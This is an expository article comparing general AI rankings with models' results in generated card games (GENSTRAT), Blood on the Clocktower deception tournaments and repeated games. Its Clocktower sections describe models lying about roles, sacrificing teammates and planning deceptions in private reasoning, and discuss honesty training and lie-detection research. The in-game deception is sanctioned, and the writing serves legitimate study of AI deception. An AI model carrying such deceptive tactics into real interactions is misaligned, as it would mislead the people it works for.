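Comparing a general ranking with game results usually means combining tables from different sources, which often have only about six models in common. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) made the comparison in a single study of twelve models. The models played card games newly generated by a program, and the team compared the results with LMArena's scores. They chose their method of analysis before looking up any of those scores, so they could not pick the one that gave the most striking answer.

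These games also leave less room for memorised strategy than GameBench's lesser-known ones, because a program had only just produced them.

### How the program builds a game

GENSTRAT assembles two-player betting games from modules such as dealing, betting, and peeking at, swapping or stealing a card. Each module comes with its own rule text, so the program can also write the rulebook. A number called the seed fixes every choice, so anyone with the seed and the settings can rebuild the same game. One setting controls how often complicated features appear. The games resemble Kuhn poker, the three-card game in GTBench, when this setting is at its lowest values.

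Many random combinations make poor games, so GENSTRAT plays each candidate 2,000 times with random moves and rejects it if, for example, one seat wins more than 65% of the decided rounds. Of 12,351 seeds, 2,000 passed. Shadarevian and colleagues then chose 50 games that differed from one another as much as possible, so unusual games are more common in the benchmark than in the generator's normal output.

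### One of the games

Seed 4643 produced one of the eight hardest games in the set. The deck has eight cards: the ten, jack, queen and king of clubs and hearts. Alice and Bob each start with 10 chips, put 3 into the pot and receive three cards. At the end, the hand with the higher total wins. A jack counts 11 and a queen 12. A king counts 13 but carries a penalty of 3, so it is worth no more than a ten. A pair of jacks earns 3 extra points.

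Before the betting, some hands let a player look at one of the opponent's cards. Alice needs three clubs or none, which happens in one deal out of seven, and Bob needs at least two clubs or none, which happens in four out of seven. In the first betting round, players may bet as much as they like. If neither folds and both still have more than 3 chips, there is a second round. Each player may first take another look at an opposing card, with a 50% chance of having to pay a chip for it. Both then draw a card and bet again, one chip at a time. After the betting, players can sometimes swap cards, and sometimes both secretly choose "press", "hold" or "bluff", with a chip or two at stake.

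A player who buys the second look, just before the draw, learns nothing they would not know by their next decision. Six of the eight cards are already in the players' hands, so the two draws empty the deck. Each player then holds four cards and can deduce that the opponent holds the other four. To notice this in advance, a player has to read ahead to the next phase and count the deck.

### Five measures of complexity

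Shadarevian and colleagues scored each game on five scales, using simulated play by simple programs instead of results from language models:

| Scale | What it measures |
|---|---|
| State space | how many different situations a player can face |
| Temporal contingency | how far the comparison between actions depends on hidden cards and later play |
| Opponent dependence | how far that comparison changes with the opponent's strategy |
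| Precision | how much a player loses by choosing an option next to the best one |
| Information | how much a player loses by ignoring their own cards |

Temporal contingency matters most for the results. For each decision, the program tries every action in the same set of possible futures and splits the variance of the outcomes into three parts: the average effect of the action, the luck of the future, and the interaction between the two. The score is the interaction's share, averaged over decisions:

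$$\text{temporal contingency}=\text{average of }\frac{V_{\text{interaction}}}{V_{\text{total}}}$$

Suppose two futures are equally likely. If betting yields 3 chips in the first and −1 in the second, while checking yields 1 and −3, betting is better by 2 chips in both futures, so the score is 0. If betting yields 3 and −3 while checking yields 1 and −1, betting is better in the first future and checking is better in the second. The total variance is then 5, of which 4 is luck and 1 is interaction, so the score is 0.2.

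The score also rises when the better action depends on a card the player cannot see, so it measures more than the planning its name suggests. A single guess about a hidden coin requires no planning but would receive the maximum score of 1.

Opponent dependence also covers less than its name suggests. Shadarevian and colleagues calculated how much a player would gain by choosing the best action against a known opponent rather than against a mixed population. In every game, the estimated gain was no more than 5% of the typical swing in chips from one deal to another. The benchmark therefore gives players little reason to adapt to a particular opponent.

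### The tournament

Nine models played one another in April and May 2026. Three newer ones joined in September and met only three to five opponents each. The models played each of 20,206 deals twice, for a total of over 40,000 matches. As in Game Arena's poker, they swapped seats the second time to reduce the effect of luck. They played each deal separately, with no memory of the opponent.

The leaderboard works like a Bradley-Terry fit, except that differences in strength predict the average margin in chips instead of the chance of winning. The strengths add up to zero. Here they are beside LMArena's scores of 11 November, which correct for the style of the answers:

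| Model | Strength (chips per game) | Strength without Llama in the field (95% interval) | LMArena score (place) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +0.72 | +0.50 (0.30 to 0.70) | 1474 (5th) |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.64 | +0.41 (0.32 to 0.50) | 1475 (4th) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +0.63 | +0.40 (0.20 to 0.61) | 1497 (2nd) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.63 | +0.35 (0.28 to 0.43) | 1487 (3rd) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.45 | +0.18 (0.07 to 0.29) | 1472 (6th) |
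| Claude Fable 5.1 | +0.45 | +0.20 (0.00 to 0.39) | 1502 (1st) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.15 | −0.06 (−0.14 to 0.01) | – |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.05 | −0.17 (−0.25 to −0.09) | 1452 (7th) |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | −0.14 | −0.35 (−0.44 to −0.27) | 1417 (10th) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | −0.47 | −0.66 (−0.74 to −0.58) | 1433 (9th) |
| Qwen 3.5 | −0.55 | −0.79 (−0.88 to −0.70) | 1441 (8th) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.56 | – | 1318 (11th) |

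The top four models are too close to rank. Astra beat GPT-5.4 by 0.02 chips per game over 260 paired deals, and it lost to Gemini 3.1 Pro by 0.05. GPT-5.4 was probably better than Sonnet 4.6, since their intervals don't overlap. Llama was far weaker than the other models. When the nine original models are rated on their own, Llama's interval runs from −2.47 to −2.27.

Illegal or unreadable answers distorted several MindGames rankings but had little effect in GENSTRAT. The software replaced each one with a random legal move and continued the game. Seven of the twelve models never gave such an answer, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which gave them most often, did so on 0.33% of its moves.

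Shadarevian and colleagues had four model families play the same deals with low and high reasoning effort, and all four earned more chips with high effort. GPT-5.4 gained 0.19 chips per game (interval 0.00 to 0.36), more than the 0.09-chip gap between first and fourth place. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro's gain was statistically significant, and that gain comes from just three games.

Ranking the models by wins and losses with a Bradley-Terry fit gives an order that correlates at only 0.77 with the order by chips, because it favours models that often win by a little. The models were told to maximise expected chips, so chips are the fairer measure here.

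### What LMArena predicts

LMArena scores correlate with the GENSTRAT leaderboard at a Spearman's rho of 0.75 across eleven models (Gemini 2.5 Pro is missing from the comparison). This is close to the 0.77 for six models in GTBench. Eleven models is still a small sample, so the approximate 95% interval is wide, from 0.26 to 0.93.

Most of this agreement comes from the split between the tournament's top six models and the other five. LMArena ranks every model in the first group above every model in the second, so it matches the tournament's order on all 30 pairs across the groups. Within the top six, it matches on only 5 of 15 pairs, and rho is −0.37. About a quarter of random orders would give a rho at least that negative, so this is weak evidence that the ranking is reversed. These six models are also within 30 LMArena points of one another, so the votes barely separate them.

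Among the models LMArena rated, 39 pairs met in the tournament, and the model with the higher LMArena score won more chips in 31 of them. It did so in all 18 pairings between the top six and the other five, and in 7 of the 10 among those five. Among the top six, the higher-scored model won only 6 of 11 pairings, so LMArena scores predicted the winner between two frontier models in these games about as well as chance.

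The agent ranked higher on the tournament's own leaderboard won 34 of the 39 pairings, but the leaderboard summarizes those same matches. In the largest exception, Fable 5.1 beat the higher-ranked GPT-5.4 by 0.44 chips per game over 80 paired deals, even though Fable lost to Astra by 0.84. GPT-5.4 beat Sonnet 4.6, which beat Fable by 0.08, so these three results form a cycle. However, none of the results that contradict the leaderboard is statistically significant, including Fable's win over GPT-5.4.

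Removing a single model can change the overall correlation considerably. Rho drops to 0.66 without Llama, which is last in both rankings, and rises to 0.84 without Fable 5.1, which came first on LMArena but sixth in the tournament. Qwen 3.5 also placed lower in the tournament than on LMArena, while Astra and GPT-5.4 rose from fifth and fourth to first and second.

Astra's and Fable's places suggest the problem may lie partly with LMArena's use of votes, not with general rankings as such. Both the ECI and the Artificial Analysis index rank Astra above Fable 5.1, as the tournament does. Two other studies found that benchmark results can match game results at least as well as LMArena did here. In *The Token Games* (2026), models challenge each other with puzzles, and their Elo ratings have correlations of 0.69 to 0.84 with scores on five benchmarks. *AI GameStore* (2026), which tests models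 on games made for people, reports a 0.94 correlation between its ranking and the Artificial Analysis index. That figure covers seven models, and the games in both studies differ from GENSTRAT's, so the comparison is only suggestive.

A few of the generated games would predict results on the rest better than LMArena does. Shadarevian and colleagues repeatedly drew five of the 50 games at random and ranked the models on those alone. The median correlation with the full leaderboard was 0.89, but in 5% of draws the correlation was 0.68 or lower. These figures somewhat overstate how well five games predict the rest, because the five also count towards the full leaderboard.

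### New games and a market

A fairer test uses games that played no part in the leaderboard. Shadarevian and colleagues first generated ten more betting games and predicted each model's strength in them before any match. They then generated ten card games without betting. Finally, they used the same software to build six games of other kinds, three of them card games. In Hidden Agenda, players have secret objectives, and the game ends with a round of accusations. In Market Salad, players draft cards from a common market, including some that subtract points. In Declare Race, a player can end the game with a claim that the other player may challenge.

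The fourth game uses a board of hexagons that players can only partly see, with face-down tiles and secret goals. In the fifth, two firms sell competing products over several rounds and decide when to pay for a redesign. In the sixth, two parties negotiate four issues in a contract, and neither knows what the other values. The fifth and sixth games are not zero-sum.

The published strengths also allow a comparison with LMArena game by game. These are the rank correlations, each across ten models:

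| Games | GENSTRAT leaderboard | LMArena |
|---|---|---|
| Ten fresh betting games | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Ten card games without betting | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Hidden Agenda | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| Market Salad | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| Declare Race | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| Board game | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Market | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Negotiation | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Last six games pooled | 0.95 | 0.72 |

LMArena predicts results as well as the leaderboard does in the board game and the market, where all five frontier models finished above all five others. It predicts them much less well in the three new card games and the negotiation. Fable 5.1 again accounts for much of the difference. It came first in the board game and third in the market but sixth to eighth in the three card games. In the negotiation, DeepSeek V3.1 came fourth despite having the second-lowest LMArena score of the ten.

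The correlations for individual games are imprecise. Each of the six games has only 30 or 36 pairs of matches for ten models, so each model plays in about seven pairs. With ten models, a correlation of 0.31 is compatible with anything from −0.40 to 0.79. Pooling the games averages out part of this noise, which helps explain why the leaderboard agrees better with the six games together than with any one of them.

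In the negotiation, models that ranked higher on the leaderboard earned more for themselves (0.82), but the total value of the deals followed the leaderboard less closely (0.54). With one exception, only the five weaker models accepted deals worth less to them than no deal.

### Controlling for general ability

Both the leaderboard and the new games might simply reflect general ability, and then a correlation between them would reveal nothing specific to games. Shadarevian and colleagues tested this with a partial correlation, which estimates how closely two rankings agree once we remove what a third ranking already explains. If *x* is the leaderboard, *y* the strength in the new games and *z* LMArena, then

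$$r_{xy\cdot z}=\frac{r_{xy}-r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

The leaderboard correlates at 0.95 with the six new games, and LMArena correlates at 0.72 with both. Controlling for LMArena, the partial correlation between the leaderboard and the new games is (0.95 − 0.72²) / (1 − 0.72²) = 0.90, with an interval from 0.34 to 1.00. Controlling for the leaderboard instead, the partial correlation between LMArena and the new games is only 0.16.

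The test the team fixed in advance gave an even higher figure, 0.98. It covers only Hidden Agenda, Market Salad and the board game, the three that all ten models had finished by then. In these games, the leaderboard correlates with the results at 0.99 and LMArena at 0.68. The figures for all six games come from a later check, but they summarize the results better because they include the market and the negotiation.

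So models that do better in the 50 betting games than their LMArena scores suggest also tend to do better in quite different games. The reason could be a skill at strategic play that voters don't notice, or general ability that LMArena measures badly, since the test removes only the part of general ability that the votes capture. Repeating the test with the ECI or the Artificial Analysis index instead of LMArena would help separate the two explanations.

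Familiarity with poker is a less likely explanation. If models did well because they recognised poker, the leaderboard should match results best in games similar to Kuhn poker. Shadarevian and colleagues measured each game's distance from two small poker games and found no such pattern. Before they adjusted for complexity, the frontier models' lead grew with distance from poker.

### Differences from game to game

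A model's strength varies a good deal across the 50 games. After subtracting estimated noise from both variances, Shadarevian and colleagues found that the variance specific to particular combinations of model and game was 0.34 times the variance of the models' overall strengths (interval 0.20 to 0.54). Without Llama, whose weakness inflates the overall differences, the ratio was 0.65 (0.14 to 1.31).

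These are ratios of variances, which makes the game-specific differences look smaller than they are. Measured in chips, the standard deviation is 0.87 for overall strength and 0.51 for game-specific departures from it. Without Llama, the figures are 0.44 and 0.36. If both are normally distributed, the stronger of two models other than Llama would have the real advantage in about 78% of the games. Given the uncertainty in the ratio, that figure could be anywhere between 73% and 89%. So even a general ranking that matched overall strength perfectly would be wrong about the favourite in roughly one game out of five.

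Strong models have a larger advantage in games with more temporal contingency. The gap between the top six models and the bottom three is 1.89 chips per game wider in the highest third of games on this scale than in the lowest third. For state space, the gap is 1.73 chips wider. The gap shrinks as opponent dependence and precision increase.

On the eight hardest games, the gap between the first and last models is 5.6 chips, compared with 3.3 over all 50. Shadarevian and colleagues chose the weights that define "hardest" to separate the models, so some widening is unsurprising. But measuring difficulty by temporal contingency alone, which uses no results from the models, produces a similar pattern. Part of the widening comes from larger stakes. Relative to each game's typical payoff, the gap on the eight hardest games is 1.35 times the gap over all 50, rather than 1.7 times.

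Long rulebooks are another possible cause. They range from about 8,600 to almost 39,000 characters, and games with more possible situations tend to have longer rules. Adjusting for length reduces Llama's loss per step on the state-space scale from 0.51 to 0.20 chips, so some of its apparent strategic weakness may come from difficulty reading long instructions.

Astra ranks first overall but eighth of twelve on the easiest third of the games. One of these games has three cards, a jack, a queen and a king, and both players know who holds the queen. The other player should always bet with the king and, at equilibrium, bluff with the jack nine times out of thirteen. Astra worked this out and bluffed, but when Llama held the queen, it called every bet, so Astra lost six chips on each bluff.

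Llama's habit isn't a mistake against a player who bluffs at exactly that rate, because calling and folding then earn the same. It is a serious mistake against players who bet only with the king, and hardly any of the models bluffed in this game. Most opponents could therefore profit from Llama's habit, but theoretically correct play gave up that profit. Nobody could have predicted Astra's poor result from a general ranking, or even from a perfect solution of the game, without knowing Llama's habit.

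The first version of *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and Kotawala, 2026), which used nine models and six scales, reported that the results of GPT-5 and Claude varied more between similar games than those of Gemini 3.1 Pro. But with the revised scales, this variation is 0.12 for GPT-5.4, 0.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The method cannot resolve differences below about 0.1, so only Llama, at 0.35, clearly stands out.

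### The ceiling in solved games

When two players take both seats of these games equally often, neither can do better than break even on average against an opponent who plays an equilibrium strategy. Once a model makes no mistakes that lower its average score, greater ability can't improve its result against that opponent.

Shadarevian and colleagues computed equilibria for 27 of the 50 games and had ten models play 1,080 matches against the equilibrium strategies. The five frontier models lost 0.004 chips per deal on average, which is indistinguishable from zero (interval −0.24 to +0.28). The three weakest models lost 0.88 chips per deal (0.46 to 1.32), and no model beat the equilibrium.

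They also examined 66,306 individual decisions from the tournament, in 24 of the solved games. A decision has zero regret if no other action would have earned more, assuming equilibrium play from then on. On the easiest third of the games, frontier models made zero-regret decisions 98% of the time and the weakest models 89%. On the hardest third, the figures were 93% and 69%, but only two games from that third were small enough to score. Astra's rate was 99.1% overall and at least 98.6% in each third.

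Small games therefore can't show which of two frontier models is better, just as tic-tac-toe couldn't separate the strongest models in Rada and Lisý's experiment, which all drew. When Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose different actions in a solved game, both choices were optimal 83% of the time. When neither player has an advantage, failing to predict the winner is not a fault in a general ranking. Most of the other 23 games are too large to solve on one machine. They include nearly all the hardest ones, where the frontier models differ most, so the ceiling alone does not explain LMArena's poor record within the top six.

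The ceiling also applies only against opponents who play an equilibrium. To test play against weaker strategies, Shadarevian and colleagues had three models write fixed strategy programs for 20 games. On five solved games, they scored each player from 0 for the worst possible response to the program to 1 for the best. GPT-5.4 scored 1.02 when it could read the program (the excess over 1 is noise) and 0.81 when it could not. Llama scored 0.53 either way. Across all 20 games, each extra chip of tournament strength went with about 1.1 more chips won against programs the model could read (0.76 to 1.41). Tournament strength therefore carries over to opponents that aren't language models, and it helps whenever their play can be exploited.

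### Single deals and longer matches

Players in GENSTRAT meet for a single deal and keep no memory of each other, so opponents can't learn their habits and exploit them. The models rarely randomised their moves, although equilibrium play often requires it. Astra received the same prompt ten times in each situation that called for randomising, and varied its answer in only 9% of those situations. In the solved games, an opponent who knew these habits would gain only about 0.02 chips per deal against Astra, 0.06 on average against the top models and 0.13 against the weakest.

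A judge model scored 9,778 of the players' written explanations. Careful reasoning about one's own hand was associated with higher winnings in games where private information mattered, as was planning ahead in games with high temporal contingency. Reasoning about the opponent was not associated with higher winnings in single deals, which is what one would expect when players have no earlier deals to learn from.

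A player's rank may change when matches last longer. Gemini 3.1 Pro tied for third in GENSTRAT's betting games but came second to last in the full-length poker of *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, where opponents have time to notice and exploit a habit. The two studies also differ in their models and scoring, so match length is only one possible explanation.

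## Blood on the Clocktower: bluffing and deduction in conversation

In GENSTRAT's card games, players bluff by betting, and an opponent who doubts a bluff can only call or fold. In Blood on the Clocktower, a party game similar to Werewolf, players bluff by telling a story that others can question, check against what they know and return to several in-game days later. A liar has to remember the story, fit new facts into it and get teammates to support it.

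### The rules and their false clues

A good team plays against a smaller evil team led by the Demon. The evil players know one another, while each good player knows only their own role. During the day, everyone talks, publicly or privately, and votes on whom to execute. At night, the Demon secretly kills a player. The good team wins by executing the Demon, and the evil team wins if the Demon kills off the good team first.

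Every role has its own power, and many powers provide information. The Undertaker, for example, learns the role of each executed player. But some of the information is false. Clocktower Radio's *How It Works*, the guide to one tournament of this game, describes the Fortune Teller, who picks two players at night and learns whether either is the Demon. Throughout the game, one innocent player also appears to the Fortune Teller as the Demon. So an honest player can accuse an innocent one, and a liar can explain contradictions in their story by claiming to have received false information.

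### Patel's 386 games

For *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026) had language models play 386 games of Blood on the Clocktower against each other. In each game, all the good players were copies of one model and all the evil players were copies of another. He spent about $20,000 on the experiment.

GPT-6 Astra came first, about 430 Elo points above Claude Opus 4.6. Patel equates this gap with Astra winning about 92% of their games. The Elo formula gives the same percentage for a 430-point gap, so the figure is probably a prediction from the ratings rather than a count of direct matches.

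For a third model, GPT-5.4, the ratings come from Blanco (2026), in *El benchmark donde las IA mienten para ganar*, an article on a web-hosting company's blog. He puts GPT-5.4 580 points below Astra, and so about 150 below Opus 4.6. Here are the three models' results beside their general scores:

| Model | ECI | LMArena | Patel's Elo, relative to Opus 4.6 | Clocktower Radio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
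| GPT-6 Astra | 167 | 1474 | +430 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.6 | 1503 | 0 | 1617 ± 70 |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.2 | 1475 | −150 | 1681 ± 53 (low effort) |

Epoch AI's index puts Astra 11 points above Opus 4.6, a wide gap on that index, and Astra also won the game very lopsidedly. LMArena ranked Opus 4.6 higher. Its score of 1503 in IT之家's November standings implies that voters would prefer its answer to Astra's about 54% of the time. Benchmarks therefore predicted the winner better than votes did, even though this game consists largely of talk. This counts against the conjecture that human votes on chats would be the better predictor for games in which players talk.

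Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 are less than a point apart on the ECI, too close to rank one above the other. Patel's 150-point gap would mean Opus 4.6 wins about 70% of their games. But on Clocktower Radio's leaderboard, which predates Astra, GPT-5.4 leads by 64 points, even at a low reasoning setting. The margin of error on that difference is about 88 points, so the two could be level there.

The two tournaments use different harnesses. Clocktower Radio requires players to compress their memories as the game goes on and to consider several explanations of the evidence before they act. Its developers report that the second requirement improved play considerably, even among models that already reasoned at length. It presumably helps most when a model tends to settle on the first plausible explanation.

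Patel's experiment is also small, and it has one author and no peer review. A round robin of ten models has 45 pairings, so 386 games would leave fewer than nine for each. In an earlier copy of Clocktower Radio's leaderboard, Gemini 3.1 Pro's rating has a margin of error of ±78 points after 40 matches of two games each. If Patel's ratings are about as precise, the difference between two of them has a margin of error of roughly ±110 points. Astra's lead over Opus 4.6 is much larger than that, but the gap between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 is only slightly larger. Halving the margin of error would take four times as many games. According to Blanco, the project's website has published 538 games with every player's full reasoning, so other researchers can at least check how the models won.

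Teams of identical copies may also behave differently from mixed ones. Suppose each of five good players has a 30% chance of believing a certain lie. If they judge independently, a majority will believe it only 16% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, a majority will believe it 30% of the time. Copies may also find it easier to guess what their teammates are planning. Patel's ratings therefore measure which model makes the better team, and they are weaker evidence about how one copy would do among players that aren't copies of it.

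### How two true statements protected a Demon

In one game that Patel retells, Astra played the evil team and Claude Opus 5.5 the good team. Astra's Demon, Harper, claimed to be the Investigator, a good role that learns who might be evil. Harper's teammate Alex was the Baron, whose power keeps working after death. Alex offered in a whisper to be accused, pointing out that if the good team had an Undertaker, that player would see the Baron's role and confirm Harper's story.

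Harper accused Alex, and the good players executed Alex. Their Undertaker announced that Alex had been the Baron and concluded that Harper's information was real. Harper became the most trusted player and survived until evil won.

The accusation and the Undertaker's report were both true. The main lie was about how Harper knew. To maintain it, Harper had to keep posing as an Investigator for the rest of the game. Harper and Alex also had to agree on the plan in secret and predict what a player they hadn't yet identified would conclude from Alex's death.

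How much should the good players have trusted Harper? Suppose they began by thinking it equally likely that Harper was an honest Investigator or an evil player, and that an honest Investigator's accusation would hit an evil player half the time. Let *s* be the chance that an evil player would sacrifice a teammate in this way. Once the Undertaker confirms the accusation, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{honest}\mid\text{confirmed})=\frac{0.5\times0.5}{0.5\times0.5+0.5\times s}=\frac{0.5}{0.5+s}$$

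If evil players sacrifice a teammate only 5% of the time, Harper has a 91% chance of being honest. At 25%, the chance drops to 67%, and at 50%, the good players learn nothing from the confirmation. The right conclusion therefore depends on the opponents, and a team that assumes evil players always protect each other will make the mistake that Alex anticipated.

Another game, in which Opus 5.5 played evil against Opus 4.6, depended on a similar inference. The good players had correctly identified the Demon, Jules, but one of Jules's teammates had the power to become the new Demon if Jules died. She joined the accusers on the condition that, if Jules's execution didn't end the game, they would next execute a player who claimed to be the Saint. That player really was the Saint, and executing the Saint gives evil an immediate win. The Saint agreed, confident that Jules's death would end the game.

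The good players could have considered that the Demon might have an heir. In Clocktower Radio's 1,560 games, such an heir took over from a dead Demon 137 times, while about 916 Demon deaths ended the game. The game therefore continued after roughly one in eight of these deaths.

Patel picked these games because the play impressed him, so they show what the models can do at their best but are weak evidence of how often they play that well.

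### Deceiving and detecting as separate skills

An overall rating combines how well a model lies with how well it sees through lies. One can separate the two by giving each model *i* a detection rating $D_i$ and a lying rating $L_i$. The chance that a good team of model *i* beats an evil team of model *j* is then

$$p=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(h+D_i-L_j)/400}}$$

where *h* is the advantage that the rules give the good side. Set *h* to zero and suppose that Astra and Opus 4.6 are equally good liars. If Astra's detection rating is 430 points above their shared lying rating, and Opus 4.6's is 430 points below it, Astra wins 92% of the games in either role. As good, it sees through Opus 4.6's lies. As evil, it fools Opus 4.6 with lies no better than Opus 4.6's own. A high win rate as evil can therefore come from gullible opponents.

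The real results may resemble this example. Blanco reports that OpenAI's lead comes from playing the good role, because its models are more sceptical of a single piece of evidence, and that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are nearly equal at lying. His account is second-hand and not fully reliable, since he says Harper persuaded Alex to make the sacrifice, while Patel says it was Alex's idea.

Clocktower Radio lists win rates by role for 27 entries, some of them the same model at different settings. These are twelve of them:

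| Model | Wins as good | Wins as evil |
|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 83% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 (low) | 79% | 52% |
| GPT-5.2 (medium) | 76% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (low) | 71% | 46% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 69% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67% | 63% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (reasoning) | 67% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 66% | 40% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54% | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini (medium) | 52% | 33% |
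| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13% | 37% |
| **All games** | **60%** | **40%** |

Across all 27 entries, the rank correlation between the two columns is 0.82, so models that detect lies well usually also lie well. Among the ten highest-rated entries, the correlation is −0.24. Selection explains part of that drop, because a model that is weak in one role can reach the top ten only by being strong in the other. The win rates are also imprecise. In the earlier copy of the leaderboard, models had played only 25 to 96 matches, with one game in each role per match.

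Both skills follow general capability when the capability gap is wide. In both roles, Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 better than GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek V4 Pro better than V3.2, and Mistral's large model better than its small one. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 both did far better than Haiku 4.5, although Sonnet was slightly ahead of Opus in each role.

The models differ more in detection than in deception. Their win rates range from 13% to 83% when playing good, but only from 17% to 63% when playing evil. DeepSeek V3.2 is the clearest example of a model with one skill but not the other. It won about as often as the average evil team, but had the lowest win rate of any model when playing good.

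Other games of this kind give similar evidence, though most of it is weaker. Foaster's *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals* rates seven models separately as werewolves and as villagers. Each pair played ten games, and The Decoder reports that GPT-5 won 96.7% of its games (58 of 60). If it played each role equally often, it won at least 28 of 30 games in each, so one of the strongest models of 2025 excelled at both skills. Kaggle's Werewolf ratings also distinguish roles, and there too GPT-5 mini was weak in all of them.

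According to *Lies We Can See* (2026), O'Gara found in 2023, using a murder game called Hoodwinked, that stronger models deceived mainly by arguing more persuasively than weaker ones, and differed less in their actions. This advantage would be easy to miss in a game without conversation.

*The Better Angels of Our Machines* describes a tournament of seventeen games in which a cheap model, DeepSeek's v4-flash, won the Mafia title at six hundredths of a cent per move. Claude Fable 5 won the overall title, one Elo point ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro. One Mafia title is weak evidence against general rankings, because luck plays a large part in hidden-role games and unreadable moves can decide them, as they did in MindGames' Secret Mafia.

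### Does reluctance to lie cost games?

AI companies train their models to be honest, so a capable model might lose when playing on the evil team because it won't lie or lies half-heartedly. General rankings would not reflect this weakness, since their tests seldom reward deception.

Training can change how readily a model lies. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tried to make dishonest models tell the truth. Further training on general examples of avoiding deception and prompts that encourage honesty were among the methods that worked best. But a model could learn not to deceive its users and still treat a bluff in a game as fair play.

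A friendly disposition might make a model win less often, as a vendor's experiment illustrates. *A Robot is Sprinting Towards You* (Liang, 2026) describes a 30-game battle royale among eleven models. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast won 43% of the games, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept proposing alliances and telling the others where it was. But on Clocktower Radio, where evil players have to deceive, Sonnet 4.6 won 46% of its games as evil and Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning won 37%. The difference is within the margin of error, but there is no sign that Sonnet's friendliness made it worse at deceiving.

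Some observers have seen models avoid outright lies. In *Which AI Lies Best?*, a discussion on Hacker News, one user wrote that models in such games never claimed a role they didn't hold, and another guessed that safety training was the reason. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) had models play a text version of Among Us, in which a few impostors try to kill the crew without being caught. According to *Lies We Can See*, the models in that study mostly equivocated and seldom lied outright. An evasive answer may be enough in Among Us, where players mainly discuss where they were and what they saw. It is riskier in Clocktower, where the others will soon ask which role a player holds.

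In Clocktower, models claim false roles, as Harper did when claiming to be the Investigator. Clocktower Radio also counts 241 fake uses of the Slayer's power, a public shot that kills its target if the target is the Demon. Most presumably came from players pretending to be the Slayer. False statements can also be honest mistakes, and people argue over this distinction in the forum thread *It’s really difficult to get AIs to be dishonest or evil*. In Patel's games, the models' private messages and reasoning show whether a false statement was deliberate. Before she backed the execution, the heiress had noted privately that Jules's death would make her the Demon and that the good players couldn't know.

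The heiress was a Claude model. If Anthropic's training had made its models much more reluctant to lie than OpenAI's, Claude models should do worse as evil than their results as good suggest, but Blanco reports near equality. On Clocktower Radio, all three Claude models do rank lower as evil than as good. Opus 4.6 is 12th of 27 as good and 14th as evil, Sonnet 4.6 drops from a tie for 7th to 9th, and Haiku 4.5 from a tie for 18th to 24th. But Gemini 3.1 Pro drops further, from 2nd to 10th, so this pattern is weak evidence of anything specific to Claude.

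These comparisons can't detect a reluctance to lie that all the models share. Evil teams won only 40% of Clocktower Radio's games, which might reflect this reluctance or rules and prompts that favour the good side. Honesty tests could help distinguish these explanations. Scale Labs' *MASK* separates honesty from knowledge by establishing what a model believes, then checking whether the model contradicts that belief under pressure to lie. If reluctance to lie makes models lose, those that score high on this test should win less often on the evil team than lower-scoring models with the same win rate on the good team.

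*Four Bridges* (2026) studies the inclination to deceive more directly. Its game has one informed agent among uninformed ones, and a panel of judges grades deception and scepticism separately. The study also intervenes on the model's internals. If this kind of intervention could change a model's willingness to lie without affecting its other abilities, having both versions play the Demon would show how many more games the model loses when it is less willing to lie.

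## Repeated games and clembench: coordination and cooperation

In Blood on the Clocktower, one team wins and the other loses. When two companies trade for years, both can do well or both can do badly, so it is less clear which has won. One can measure an agent's own payoff, its payoff relative to its partner's, or their joint payoff. A general ranking may predict one of these but not another.

### Three meanings of winning

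In Battle of the Sexes, an old textbook game, two players choose at the same time between football and ballet. Both want to end up in the same place, but the first player prefers football and the second prefers ballet. The first player's points come first in each cell:

| | Second chooses football | Second chooses ballet |
|---|---|---|
| **First chooses football** | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |
| **First chooses ballet** | 0, 0 | 7, 10 |

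The prisoner's dilemma, familiar from GTBench and MindGames, has these payoffs:

| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First cooperates** | 8, 8 | 0, 10 |
| **First defects** | 10, 0 | 5, 5 |

Suppose two invented agents, Stubborn and Flexible, play ten rounds of each game. Stubborn always chooses its favourite option in Battle of the Sexes and always defects in the prisoner's dilemma. Flexible starts with football in Battle of the Sexes and then alternates between the two options. In the prisoner's dilemma it plays tit-for-tat, copying the other player's last move.

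| Pairing | Battle of the Sexes | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Stubborn and Flexible | 50, 35 | 55, 45 |
| Two copies of Stubborn | 0, 0 | 50, 50 |
| Two copies of Flexible | 85, 85 | 80, 80 |

Stubborn beats Flexible on relative payoff in both games. On joint payoff, two copies of Flexible do far better than two copies of Stubborn. Which agent has the higher own payoff depends on their partners. If each agent plays once against the other and once against a copy of itself, Flexible averages 60 points to Stubborn's 25 in Battle of the Sexes, and 62.5 to 52.5 in the prisoner's dilemma. But against partners that always give way, Stubborn would earn 100 points in either game, while Flexible would earn 50 in Battle of the Sexes and 80 in the prisoner's dilemma.

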